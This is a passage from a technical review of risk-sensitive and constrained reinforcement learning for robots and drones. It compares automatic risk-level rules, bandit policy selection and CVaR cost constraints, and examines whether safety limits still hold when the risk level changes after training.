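The automatic level led to far fewer collisions than using the mean, by about four standard errors. Its success rate was only half a standard error higher than that of $\alpha = 0.25$. The clearest gain was over $\alpha = 0.1$, which had a similar collision rate but took over 50 percent longer per flight.

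The researchers then flew a real drone 15 times per setting in three cluttered spaces. The drone never collided when it used the automatic level or a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.1, but it collided five times when it acted on the mean. Flights with the automatic level took 15 to 20 percent less time than those at $\alpha = 0.1$. The researchers did not test the real drone at an intermediate fixed level, which might have done nearly as well. In simulations with six obstacles, the drone collided in 19 percent of flights at a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5 and took 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 17 percent and 8.3 seconds for the automatic level.

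*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* tested both rules on the hard boat layouts and in the indoor drone task. The table gives success rates for the ordinary network and for PAIQN, the method that trains with random quantile weights.

| Risk level | Boat, ordinary | Boat, PAIQN | Drone, ordinary | Drone, PAIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed level | 73.3% | 82.7% | 70.2% | 84.0% |
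| Distance rule | 74.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% | 75.7% |
| Spread rule | 65.3% | 72.0% | 68.7% | 84.0% |

The comparison somewhat favours fixed levels, because an operator would not know the best one in advance. Even so, each rule did as well as the best fixed level only on the vehicle it was designed for, and the distance rule fell slightly short on the boat with PAIQN. The spread rule also depends on the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward quadruples $V_t$. The boat's rewards for reaching the goal and for colliding are twice the drone's, so the same $\eta$ would make the level react about four times as strongly on the boat.

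### Novelty

*Automatic Risk Adaptation*, or ARA, makes the agent more cautious in unfamiliar states. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, measured novelty with two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict the first one's output $f(s)$. Its prediction $g(s)$ becomes accurate in states it has seen often and stays inaccurate elsewhere. The rule is

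$$u(s) = \lVert f(s) - g(s)\rVert^2, \qquad \alpha = e^{-u(s)},$$

after dividing $u$ by its running average. A state with an average error therefore gets $\alpha = 0.37$, and one with three times the average error gets 0.05.

The researchers combined ARA with DSAC and trained a simulated two-legged robot to cross changing obstacles. This agent fell less often than every other agent at every stage of training. By the end, agents trained on the mean fell about four times as often, and agents with fixed risk levels fell up to seven times as often.

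Part of this gain probably came from walking a shorter distance. The robot earns up to 300 points for distance and loses 100 for a fall. ARA had fewer falls than the agents at fixed levels of 0.5 and 0.75 but a lower average return, so it must have walked less far.

In these experiments, the novelty signal affects only how DSAC updates the actor. Unlike the actor in RC-DSAC, this actor does not take the risk level as an input, so once training stops, an unfamiliar state would not make it more cautious. The sevenfold difference is therefore evidence that the signal makes learning safer, but not that a trained policy can adapt its risk level.

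ARA also did well when the robot's mass and friction changed by up to 20 percent between episodes. A four-legged robot earned at least 14 percent more reward than with any other setting, and a hopping robot did about as well as at the best fixed level. With constant mass and friction, however, some four-legged robots stayed cautious, explored little and performed poorly. A robot that avoids unfamiliar states never becomes familiar with them, so it can remain cautious.

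Schubert and colleagues also argue that no fixed level suits all conditions. They tested about ten levels for 100 episodes each in a small grid with lava and changing wind. In a light north wind, the failure rate was 22 percent at the best level, 27 percent on average and 33 percent at the worst. But if $\alpha$ had no effect, chance alone would put the best of ten levels at about 20 percent and the worst at about 34 percent. This experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer a changing level.

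In the later paper *DRL-ORA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) also adjust the agent's caution during learning according to how much it still doesn't know, but they choose the risk level by solving an optimization problem instead of using a fixed formula. They report better results than with fixed risk levels or hand-designed rules.

### Observed returns

A robot can also try several policies and keep the one with the highest return. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained walking policies at five risk levels on flat simulated ground, plus one with ordinary PPO. Each risk-aware policy maximizes its mean return subject to $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \ge \beta$. A policy-gradient algorithm estimates the tail from recorded trajectories, without a distributional critic.

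This constraint is not a safety limit. It applies to the return rather than a separate cost, and its threshold follows the policy's own results:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = 0.3\,q_\alpha + 0.7\,\beta_{\text{old}},$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the current returns. Suppose returns are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and $\alpha = 0.25$. The threshold approaches 25, but the CVaR is only 12.5, so the policy violates the constraint. If returns improve to between 50 and 150, the threshold rises to 75 and the CVaR to 62.5, which is still too low. The constraint keeps pushing the worst returns up without setting any standard that they must reach. While the policy violates it, the penalty coefficient rises until it hits a cap. Once returns settle, the algorithm in effect maximizes the mean plus a fixed multiple of the CVaR, much like Théate and Ernst's blended score.

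The researchers tested the policies in eight simulated settings that differed from training.

| Unseen setting | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Drifting error in the measured speed | α = 0.05, nearly twice PPO's mean and CVaR |
| Joint commands delayed by 0.05 s | α = 0.05, nearly twice PPO's mean and CVaR |
| Rough ground | Lower α generally better |
| Random pushes | Lower α generally better |
| Random friction | α = 0.25 |
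| Outdated sensor readings | α = 0.25 |
| Random motor gain | PPO |
| 20-degree slope | PPO |

The near doubling thus occurred in two of the eight settings, and PPO did best in two others.

To choose a policy on the real robot, Zeng and Dixit used a *bandit algorithm*, which balances trying uncertain options against repeating the best one so far. After each trial, it computes for every policy $k$

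$$U_k = \hat\mu_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat v_k \ln(3/\delta_e)}{N_k}} + \frac{3R\,\ln(3/\delta_e)}{N_k},$$

and runs the policy with the highest $U_k$. Here $\hat\mu_k$ and $\hat v_k$ are the mean and variance of the policy's returns so far, $N_k$ is its number of trials, and $R$ is the range of possible returns. The number $\delta_e$ shrinks slowly as trials accumulate. The last two terms are large for a policy with few trials, so the algorithm does not give up on a policy after one bad result.

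Three policies were tested on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The bandit then chose among them in seven runs per terrain. The grass terrain was artificial turf with soft cones hidden underneath.

| Terrain | Policy | Success when tested alone | Reward per second | Bandit's choices after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | α = 0.05 | 100% | 1.05 | 0% |
| Flat | α = 0.25 | 100% | 1.31 | 0% |
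| Flat | PPO | 100% | 1.35 | 100% |
| Ramp | α = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 0% |
| Ramp | α = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 | 100% |
| Ramp | PPO | 30% | 1.18 | 0% |
| Grass | α = 0.05 | 85% | 1.01 | 0% |
| Grass | α = 0.25 | 60% | 1.14 | 53% |
| Grass | PPO | 55% | 1.09 | 47% |

On flat ground and the ramp, the bandit settled on the highest-reward policy within two minutes. But it has to try unsuitable policies to learn that they are unsuitable. After 1,250 steps on the ramp (about 25 seconds), it was still choosing PPO 54 percent of the time, although PPO had failed 70 percent of its own ramp tests.

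Each trial lasts only ten control steps, or 0.2 seconds. A fall can take longer to develop, so the bandit may count the fall against whichever policy is running when the robot hits the ground, even if an earlier one caused it.

### When the signal misses a hazard

Each signal misses some hazards. The boat cannot sense vortices, so the distance rule sets $\alpha = 1$ even in a strong current if the nearest obstacle is 12 metres away. Novelty is low around a familiar hazard, such as a stairwell that a robot passes every day.

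With the spread rule, if the critic misses a possible collision, that collision neither lowers the action's CVaR nor widens the spread, which would lower $\alpha$. In his Atari audit, Prasad checked fixed-quantile critics' predictions of the difference in risk between two actions against the true difference. The average correlations in the three games were between −0.04 and 0.02, compared with 0.92 in the test corridor with visible gambles. He did not test the drone's formula, but these results are a reason to check any spread signal against real outcomes before using it.

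Even when an agent detects a hazard, changing its risk level may not help. The nano drone got stuck in a U-shaped obstacle at every risk level, including when it set the level automatically. Lowering $\alpha$ also changes nothing in an unfamiliar state where the critic predicts no bad outcomes. A separate backup action, such as the stop in Hoel and colleagues' method, does not have this problem.

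### When the level changes faster than in training

*Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) measures the total movement of the risk level as $\sum_t |\alpha_t - \alpha_{t-1}|$. For the boat and the nano drone, this total is zero in every training episode, because the level is fixed within an episode. At run time, a boat that goes from 10 metres to 2 metres from an obstacle and back has a total of 1.6. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* identifies this mismatch between training and run time as a weakness of existing methods.

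The earlier example of a boat in front of a gap shows how changing the risk level during a run can make an agent repeatedly reverse its decision. Going through immediately has a CVaR of $80 - 13/\alpha$ for any $\alpha$ of at least 0.1, and turning away for one step has a CVaR of $78 - 11.7/\alpha$, so turning away is better when $\alpha$ is below 0.65. Under the distance rule, the boat therefore heads for the gap when the nearest obstacle is more than 6.5 metres away and turns back when it is closer. If the predicted returns stay about the same, the boat can go back and forth across this 6.5-metre threshold until time runs out.

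Training with the rule switched on would correct the critic's predictions. The distance rule makes $\alpha$ a function of the boat's position, so the boat follows a single policy. The critic can learn that policy's returns if the algorithm uses the same rule to choose the next action in its targets. The spread rule also depends on its starting value, so the critic would need that value as an input.

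### When boldness earns more

A bandit that maximizes average return can undo the caution an operator wanted. If it chooses between $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ for the delivery robot, after enough trips it will choose $\alpha = 1$ almost every time, because the risky route has the higher average return.

The Go2 results on grass show the same conflict. The bandit stopped choosing the $\alpha = 0.05$ policy, which had the highest success rate but the lowest reward. That policy's success rate is about two standard errors above PPO's, assuming 20 tests each. (The paper reports 15, but most of its percentages fit only 20.) Some of the difference may come from the robot not moving, because at full speed under this policy it stopped advancing when a foot got caught in a cone. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their bandit does not account for the risk of failure or favour safer policies with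 lower rewards.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCVaR*, also let a reward-trained policy choose its own level, but they placed a safety layer between the policy and the robot. For each moving obstacle, the policy outputs a level $\beta$, along with a safety margin and the control it would prefer. The layer then applies the closest control that satisfies

$$\mu - \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta))}{\beta}\,\sigma \ \ge\ 0$$

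for every type of motion the obstacle might follow. Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a quantity $H$ that combines the distance to the obstacle with how fast it is changing. $H$ should not be negative. At $\beta = 0.05$ the probability of a negative $H$ is at most 2 percent, but at $\beta = 0.5$ it can be 21 percent. A policy that earns more by moving faster can therefore still weaken its own constraint by raising $\beta$, unless the designer caps it.

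### Compared with a level set by a person

None of these studies compared a program with a person who adjusts the level during a run. Their fixed levels correspond to an operator who chooses once, before the start. Such an operator may know things that the signals leave out, such as the presence of rocks outside the boat's permitted area. But the boat makes a decision every half second, and no operator could adjust the level that often.

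An automatic rule also requires someone to choose the 10-metre range, the step size $\eta$ or the reward that the bandit compares, and the effect of these choices on caution is harder to see than the effect of a fixed $\alpha$. As a compromise, the operator could set limits on the risk level and let the program adjust it within them. The nano drone's lower limit of 0.1 already does this in part.

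Testing the fixed levels in that range would not show whether the rule works or how safe it is, so an operator has to test the rule itself. On the easy layouts in the 2026 study, the ordinary network succeeded in 93 percent of runs with the distance rule and in 55 percent at a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5, even though the rule uses levels of 0.5 and below whenever an obstacle is within 5 metres.

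## Does a safety constraint learned in training survive a change of risk level?

A safety constraint learned at one risk level is not guaranteed to hold at another. Training fits an agent's behaviour to a cost limit at one risk level, and the published proofs do not extend to other levels. A limited search of research preprints found no study that trains an agent under a cost limit, changes its risk level afterwards and reports the cost. The evidence therefore comes from how constrained training works, small examples and experiments on related questions.

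Two risk levels need separate names. The *reward level* $\alpha_R$ is the risk level of the earlier sections, and the *cost level* $\alpha_C$ is the one in the safety constraint. With CVaR for both and a cost limit $d$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_R}(Z) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_C}(C) \le d.$$

After training, an operator might change $\alpha_R$, $\alpha_C$ or $d$. The levels $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$ are independent. For instance, *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) allows a risk-neutral objective with a risk-averse constraint. Most of the methods below use this combination, with $\alpha_R = 1$.

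### How training enforces the limit

An agent with a cost limit usually has one critic for the return and another for the cost. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, introduced the best-known version with a distributional cost critic, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic. Its cost critic predicts a normal distribution for the discounted cost still to come, with mean $Q_C(s,a)$ and variance $V_C(s,a)$. The CVaR of the worst fraction $\alpha_C$ is then

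$$\Gamma(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_C))}{\alpha_C}\sqrt{V_C(s,a)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The factor before the square root is 0 at $\alpha_C = 1$, about 0.8 at 0.5 and about 1.8 at 0.1, so a stricter cost level adds more standard deviations to the mean.

The actor maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q_R(s,a) - \lambda\,\Gamma(s,a) - \kappa\log\pi(a|s)\big],$$

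where $Q_R$ is the mean return and the last term is the usual exploration bonus. The coefficient $\lambda$ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight that rises during training while the predicted tail cost is above the limit and falls while it is below:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + h\,(\Gamma - d)\}.$$

Here $h$ is a small step size, and the algorithm averages $\Gamma$ over recorded states. After training, the actor no longer uses $\lambda$, $d$ or the cost critic, so the limit affects behaviour only through the actor's weights.

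A normal distribution is a poor model of rare accidents. Suppose an episode costs 100 with probability 0.02 and nothing otherwise. At $\alpha_C = 0.1$ the true CVaR is 20, and the normal formula gives about 27. At $\alpha_C = 0.02$ the true value is 100, but the formula gives only 36. A later version of the algorithm learns quantiles instead of assuming a normal distribution.

Inaccurate cost estimates also make the multiplier's updates unstable, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*. If the early policy is very unsafe and the limit is tight, the accumulated excess cost can drive the multiplier far too high. Zhang and colleagues replaced the running total with a weighted average of past excesses, and learned the cost distribution with a categorical critic like the one in C51.

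### Trust regions and barriers

Some methods avoid a multiplier by restricting each update of the policy. Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, estimate a proposed policy's CVaR from recorded data, again assuming normally distributed costs. The algorithm then searches a *trust region*, the set of policies close to the current one, for the policy with the highest estimated return that meets the limit.

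They proved that the true CVaR of the proposed policy $\pi'$ exceeds the estimate by at most

$$K\,D(\mu,\pi')\,D(\pi,\pi').$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy and $\mu$ is the policy that collected the data. $D$ is the largest difference between two policies' action probabilities in any state. The constant $K$ includes the term $4\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the most that a single action can change the expected future cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this term is 39,600$\,\epsilon$. It allows an extra cost of about $4\epsilon$ if both differences are 0.01, and nearly $400\epsilon$ if both are 0.1.

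This theorem comes closest to covering a change of risk level, because it concerns a policy that differs from the one already measured. But a new reward level can completely reverse a choice, which makes $D$ equal to 1 and the bound useless. The working algorithm also drops the extra term and relies on the trust region alone, because the term would make the updates too small.

Kim and Oh trained a wheeled robot in simulation at $\alpha_C = 0.125$. For a normal distribution, the CVaR at this level equals the 95 percent quantile, so the limit would hold in about 95 percent of episodes. In ten real-world episodes the robot had no violations, while an agent trained on average cost had a failure. Kim and Oh left Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic out of the real-world test because the robot it trained had learned to stay at the starting position.

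Zhang and Weng keep the policy away from the limit with a logarithmic *barrier*, a technique from interior-point optimization. Their algorithm maximizes

$$J(\pi) + \frac{1}{k}\ln\big(d - \rho(C)\big),$$

where $J$ is the objective for the return, $\rho(C)$ is the constrained risk measure of the cost and $k$ is a large constant. The barrier has the same effect on an update as a multiplier of $1/\big(k(d-\rho(C))\big)$. With $k = 20$ and a limit of 25, that is 0.005 at a cost of 15 and 0.5 at a cost of 24.9. The method needs a safe policy to start from, such as a robot that stands still.

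Zhang and Weng proved that, under certain conditions, the barrier lowers the best achievable value of $J$ by at most $1/k$ for each constraint. The theorem bounds the return the agent gives up, but does not cover violations caused by errors in the cost critic. In a navigation test that limited average cost to 25, their agent explored safely, while the older Constrained Policy Optimization did not satisfy the constraint well.

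### Results against a limit of 25

Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic, by Keswani and colleagues, adjusts the multiplier by comparing the limit with the CVaR of the actual costs of recent episodes. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic uses the critic's predictions instead, so its penalty stays too low if the critic underestimates the tail of the cost distribution. The newer method still uses a critic, an implicit quantile network, to choose which actions to avoid. "Langevin" refers to random noise the algorithm adds while training several reward critics.

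Keswani and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used simulated benchmark. A robot incurs costs for exceeding a speed limit in the velocity tasks, and mainly for entering unsafe areas or hitting obstacles in the others. The table shows average costs per episode over five training runs. SAC-Lagrangian is soft actor-critic with a multiplier on the average cost. The other two methods were trained at $\alpha_C = 0.5$.

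| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | Worst-Case SAC | Safe Langevin SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 13.7 | 10.6 | 3.6 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 7.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Walker2d velocity | 28.2 | 29.1 | 5.1 |
| Swimmer velocity | 26.9 | 16.3 | 2.4 |
| Humanoid velocity | 0.3 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| Hopper velocity | 18.6 | 15.4 | 12.5 |
| CarCircle1 | 29.3 | 15.8 | 8.9 |
| CarGoal1 | 17.3 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| PointCircle1 | 29.0 | 10.7 | 19.2 |
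| PointGoal1 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 16.9 |

Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic kept the average cost below 25 in all ten tasks, while Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic did so in nine and SAC-Lagrangian in six. Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic also got more reward than Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic in nine tasks.

These averages do not directly show whether the agents met their training constraint, which limited the cost of the worst half of episodes. Since costs are never negative, the CVaR at level $\alpha_C$ is at most the average divided by $\alpha_C$. An average of up to 12.5 therefore guarantees that the worst half of the test episodes met the limit, and Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic has such an average in seven tasks. The same guarantee for the worst tenth requires an average of at most 2.5, which the method achieves in only three tasks.

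In a driving simulator with a much stricter limit of 0.1, no method met the limit even on average. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic. An algorithm that raises its penalty whenever costs exceed the limit can still finish training above it.

Their theory covers the trained policy at the cost level used in training. If the critic's predicted CVaR is within the limit, the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most the error bound discussed earlier. Another theorem assumes a particular shape for the tail. If it is exponential, a policy that meets the CVaR limit exceeds $d$ with probability at most $\alpha_C/e$, or 18 percent at $\alpha_C = 0.5$. (The paper prints $1-\alpha_C$ in place of $\alpha_C$, which agrees with its definition of CVaR only at 0.5.)

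Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran trained policies from five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each and averaged the costs of the worst ten to get a tail cost. The limit was again 25. In three navigation tasks, no algorithm kept its tail cost within the limit. On PointGoal1, Constrained Policy Optimization had an average cost of 19 but a tail cost of 139. SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 48 on this task, compared with 20 in Keswani and colleagues' study, so even the average-cost result does not carry over reliably between studies.

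Tetteh and Fleming then trained agents with stronger constraints on PointGoal1, including some with quantile cost critics and multipliers driven by the worst recent episodes. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130. In walking and running tasks, by contrast, several methods met the tail limit and still earned high returns. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can control its tail cost only where episodes that are both safe and successful are common. In a crowded environment, even retraining may therefore fail to produce a useful policy for a stricter cost level.

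### How caution about reward can break a cost limit

Suppose the delivery robot now has to choose between a corridor and a yard. The corridor always returns 5 but is crowded, so it has a cost of 4. The yard has a cost of 1 and returns 10 or 2 with equal probability, depending on whether a gate is open. The cost limit is 2.

At $\alpha_R = 1$, the yard is worth 6, so the robot takes it and complies with the limit. For any $\alpha_R$ of at least 0.5, the yard's CVaR is $10 - 4/\alpha_R$, which is below 5 when $\alpha_R$ is below 0.8. At $\alpha_R = 0.5$, the yard is worth only 2, so the robot takes the corridor and incurs twice the permitted cost. The robot's caution protects it only from a poor return, which does not include the cost.

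A penalty helps only if it is large enough. If the multiplier fitted in training is 0.5, the robot subtracts half the cost. At $\alpha_R = 0.5$, the corridor then scores $5 - 2 = 3$ and the yard scores $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, so the robot still takes the corridor. It takes the yard only if the multiplier is above 1.

Training at $\alpha_R = 1$ does not push the multiplier that high. The yard's cost is below the limit, so with enough training the multiplier falls to zero. Retraining at $\alpha_R = 0.5$ would raise it to 1, where both routes score the same. The best policy at this risk level takes the corridor on a third of trips, for an average cost of exactly 2.

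The designer could set a multiplier above 1 from the start, which would keep the robot in the yard at every reward level. But if the limit were 5, the corridor would be permitted, and at $\alpha_R = 0.5$ the robot would needlessly give up 3 points of CVaR by staying in the yard.

A fixed multiplier did little to control the cost when conditions changed in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments. They kept the multiplier at 0.06 and varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one run for each number. The tail cost rose from 41 with one hazard to 82 with four and 177 with eight, while the return stayed near 27. Here the task changed instead of the reward level, but in both cases the multiplier no longer matches the trade-off between return and cost.

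The cost critic may fail to predict a violation. Suppose the robot starts at a depot and chooses its route later. The critic learned from a policy that always takes the yard, so it predicts a cost of 1 at the depot. After the operator sets $\alpha_R = 0.5$, the robot takes the corridor and incurs a cost of 4, but the critic still predicts 1 at the depot.

A safer design rejects every action whose predicted cost is above the limit, and uses the reward level only to choose among the rest. With this filter, the robot takes the yard at every $\alpha_R$. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) uses a related idea during exploration, comparing learned quantiles with a threshold to control the risk.

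The filter can still fail when costs add up. Suppose the robot faces three such choices in a row, each corridor now has a cost of 2, each yard has a cost of 1, and the limit on the total is 4. The critic's predictions are based on the robot taking yards from the next choice on, so the predicted cost is 4 for taking the first corridor, 3 for the second and 2 for the third. None of these exceeds the limit, so the filter allows all three corridors, for a total cost of 6. Adding the cost already incurred to each prediction would prevent this.

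A risk-conditioned policy needs similar care, because it can meet the cost limit on average over the risk levels and still exceed it at one of them. Suppose training alternates between $\alpha_R = 1$ and $\alpha_R = 0.5$ on the original two routes, with one multiplier for both. The multiplier settles at 1, where the average cost over both levels is 2. But the robot always takes the yard at $\alpha_R = 1$, at a cost of 1, so its average cost at the cautious level, $\alpha_R = 0.5$, can be 3, which is over the limit. To enforce the limit at each level, the designer would have to make the multiplier depend on $\alpha_R$ and then check the cost at every level.

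### Changing the cost level

If the agent acts with a trained actor, changing $\alpha_C$ after training doesn't affect its behaviour, only the standard by which the operator judges the policy. Yang and colleagues' results show how much that judgement can depend on the standard. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazardous area, and each step inside the area had a cost of 1. They trained agents with a limit of 15 at three cost levels and tested each on 300 episodes.

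| Constraint in training | Average cost | CVaR, α = 0.9 | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 14.3 | 15.9 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

Every agent met the constraint it trained on. The agents trained at risk levels 0.9 and 0.5 would fail if the operator judged them on the worst tenth of episodes, even though their behaviour would not change.

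For a fixed policy, a constraint that holds at one cost level also holds at every milder one, because including less costly episodes can only lower the average. In the other direction there is only a loose bound. If $\alpha' < \alpha$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha'}(C) \le \frac{\alpha}{\alpha'}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C),$$

since the worst fraction $\alpha'$ cannot contain more cost in total than the worst fraction $\alpha$. A policy that just meets a limit of 15 at $\alpha_C = 0.5$ could thus have a CVaR of 75 at 0.1. The agent trained at 0.5 came close to its own bound, with a CVaR of 17.9 at 0.1 compared with a maximum of 18. Almost all of its cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

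Training at the strictest level an operator might want would cover all the milder ones, but it can reduce performance. In the table, the agent trained at 0.1 had the lowest return. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which an agent in a maze can take a short path with a small chance of a very high cost or a long path with an acceptable fixed cost. When the high cost was unlikely enough, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic sometimes learned to take neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long path and explored too little. Their own method, which explores with more optimistic estimates, found the long path.

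If the agent uses its cost critic to score actions at run time, changing $\alpha_C$ changes its behaviour, but not always for the better. Suppose two actions have the same return. One always costs 3, and the other costs 20 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. With any positive multiplier, an agent that judges cost by its average takes the second action, whose average cost is 2. At $\alpha_C = 0.5$, that action's CVaR is 4, so the agent switches to the first. If the original constraint was an average cost of at most 2.5, the agent now violates it, because the first action's average cost is 3, even though the new cost level is stricter.

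Changing the limit $d$ in this design doesn't change the agent's choices, because the multiplier $\lambda$ is fixed and $d$ adds the same amount, $\lambda d$, to the score of every action. A policy can respond to a new limit only if its designers have prepared it to, for example by training it on many limits.

### The closest experiments

Lin and colleagues' boat experiment is the closest to a direct test, because the reward level changed only after training and the reward did not penalize leaving the permitted area. A 10 percent limit on such departures would have held at every fixed level they tested except $\alpha_R = 0.25$. But the policy was trained without a cost limit, so this does not show how a constrained policy would have behaved.

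*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) changes the costs instead of the risk level. In one test, the researchers give a trained agent new cost weights but keep the same Lagrange multiplier. They compare the agent's paths before and after the change rather than its totals, which are not comparable because a new cost function can make the task easier or harder. The test therefore does not show whether an agent keeps to the same cost limit after a change in its attitude to reward.

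Two studies varied the cost level, but they trained a separate agent for each value. At stricter levels, Keswani and colleagues found lower average costs, and Kim and Oh found fewer violations and lower rewards. In 2021, Zhang and Weng suggested maximizing the CVaR of the reward under separate risk constraints. They called this a completely new problem, as far as they knew, and left it to future work.

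Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, combined caution about reward with a limit on cost, but the limit applied only to the average cost. Their algorithm uses the Wang measure to give low-return episodes more weight in training, and adjusts the multiplier on the cost penalty at the same time. They tested it on six crowded navigation tasks with five training runs each, and set each limit at half the cost of an agent trained without any penalty.

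At $\eta = -0.5$ in the notation used here, the cautious agents reached the target cost and earned more reward than the risk-neutral methods. More caution brought the cost to its target faster but eventually reduced the reward. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that the cautious agents explored more and kept working on the situations they handled worst.

In these tasks, an agent could be cautious about reward and still meet a cost limit. But each agent was trained separately, so the multiplier could adapt to the chosen $\eta$. In the corridor example, too, retraining at $\alpha_R = 0.5$ restores compliance, while changing $\alpha_R$ alone does not. Markowitz and colleagues never changed $\eta$ after training, so their results do not show how changing it would have affected the cost.

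## Can the safety limit itself be changed at deployment?

An operator can change a trained agent's safety limit if its designers built it to allow this. Some policies take the cost limit as an input, and others track how much of it remains. One recent method penalizes a hazard that nobody had specified during training. In published tests, costs often followed the requested limit, but several methods exceeded strict limits.

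A cost limit is easier to check than a risk level, because the operator can compare the requested limit with the cost the agent incurs.

### Policies that take the limit as an input

In *budgeted reinforcement learning*, one policy learns to respect a range of limits on average cost. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) calls the limit a budget, $\beta$. The policy receives the state and the budget, and outputs an action and a budget for the next step. Its critic predicts the average return and average cost of each choice of action and next budget.

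If no single choice uses the budget exactly, the agent mixes two. When their predicted costs are $q_1 \le \beta < q_2$, it takes the costlier one with probability

$$p = \frac{\beta - q_1}{q_2 - q_1}.$$

The delivery robot collides on 10 percent of trips on route A and never on route B. With a budget of 0.05 collisions per trip, $p$ is 0.5, so the robot takes each route on half of its trips. No fixed penalty made this mix the only best choice. With a budget of 0.02, the robot takes route A on a fifth of its trips.

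Carrara and colleagues drew a random starting budget for each training episode, so that the data covered cautious and bold behaviour. They tested the policy on a dialogue system, where the cost counted users who hung up, and it respected every budget. In a driving task, the car could overtake in the opposite lane, and the cost was the share of the episode it spent there. With a budget of zero, the average cost was still about 0.1. The critic had underestimated the cost, which the researchers think may be due to limited samples or the neural network's approximation. They also proved that a training update can push two candidate solutions further apart, so learning is not guaranteed to converge, although it did in their experiments.

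Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested limits that were absent from training. Their method, CCPO, assumes that the critic's prediction splits into two parts,

$$Q(s,a\,|\,d) = \psi(s,a)^\top z(d),$$

where $\psi$ describes the state and action and $z$ depends only on the limit $d$. The critic can then estimate values at a new limit from a few that it has practised. For each limit, the algorithm solves for a separate Lagrange multiplier, uses it to compute the best action probabilities, and trains the policy to imitate them. This avoids the problem of a single multiplier that suits only one limit.

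The researchers collected training data at limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested the policy at 13 limits from 10 to 70. The table shows the average cost above the limit at the ten limits not used in training. One alternative adds the limit to the inputs of soft actor-critic (SAC). The others blend the actions of two policies trained for nearby limits with either PPO or its predecessor, TRPO.

| Task | CCPO | SAC with limit as input | Blended PPO | Blended TRPO |
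|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.8 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Car, circle | 1.5 | 12.7 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| Drone, circle | 0.5 | 15.0 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| Drone, run | 0.3 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 60.4 |
| Ant, run | 3.3 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 0.03 |

CCPO came close to the limits in every task, while each alternative failed badly in at least one. Simply giving the policy the limit was not enough when it had trained on only three limits. This might work better if training drew a new random limit for each episode, as it does with the risk level for risk-conditioned policies, but this experiment did not test that. Blending did best in two tasks but earned less reward than CCPO, 8 percent less for blended TRPO with the ant and 45 percent less for blended PPO with the drone on the circle.

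Yao and colleagues also proved a bound on the excess cost at any limit in a chosen range. The bound shrinks as the number of evenly spaced training limits grows, but it never rules out a violation. It requires the split above to hold and $z(d)$ to be close to a polynomial, which an operator can't easily check.

### Learning to follow limits from recordings

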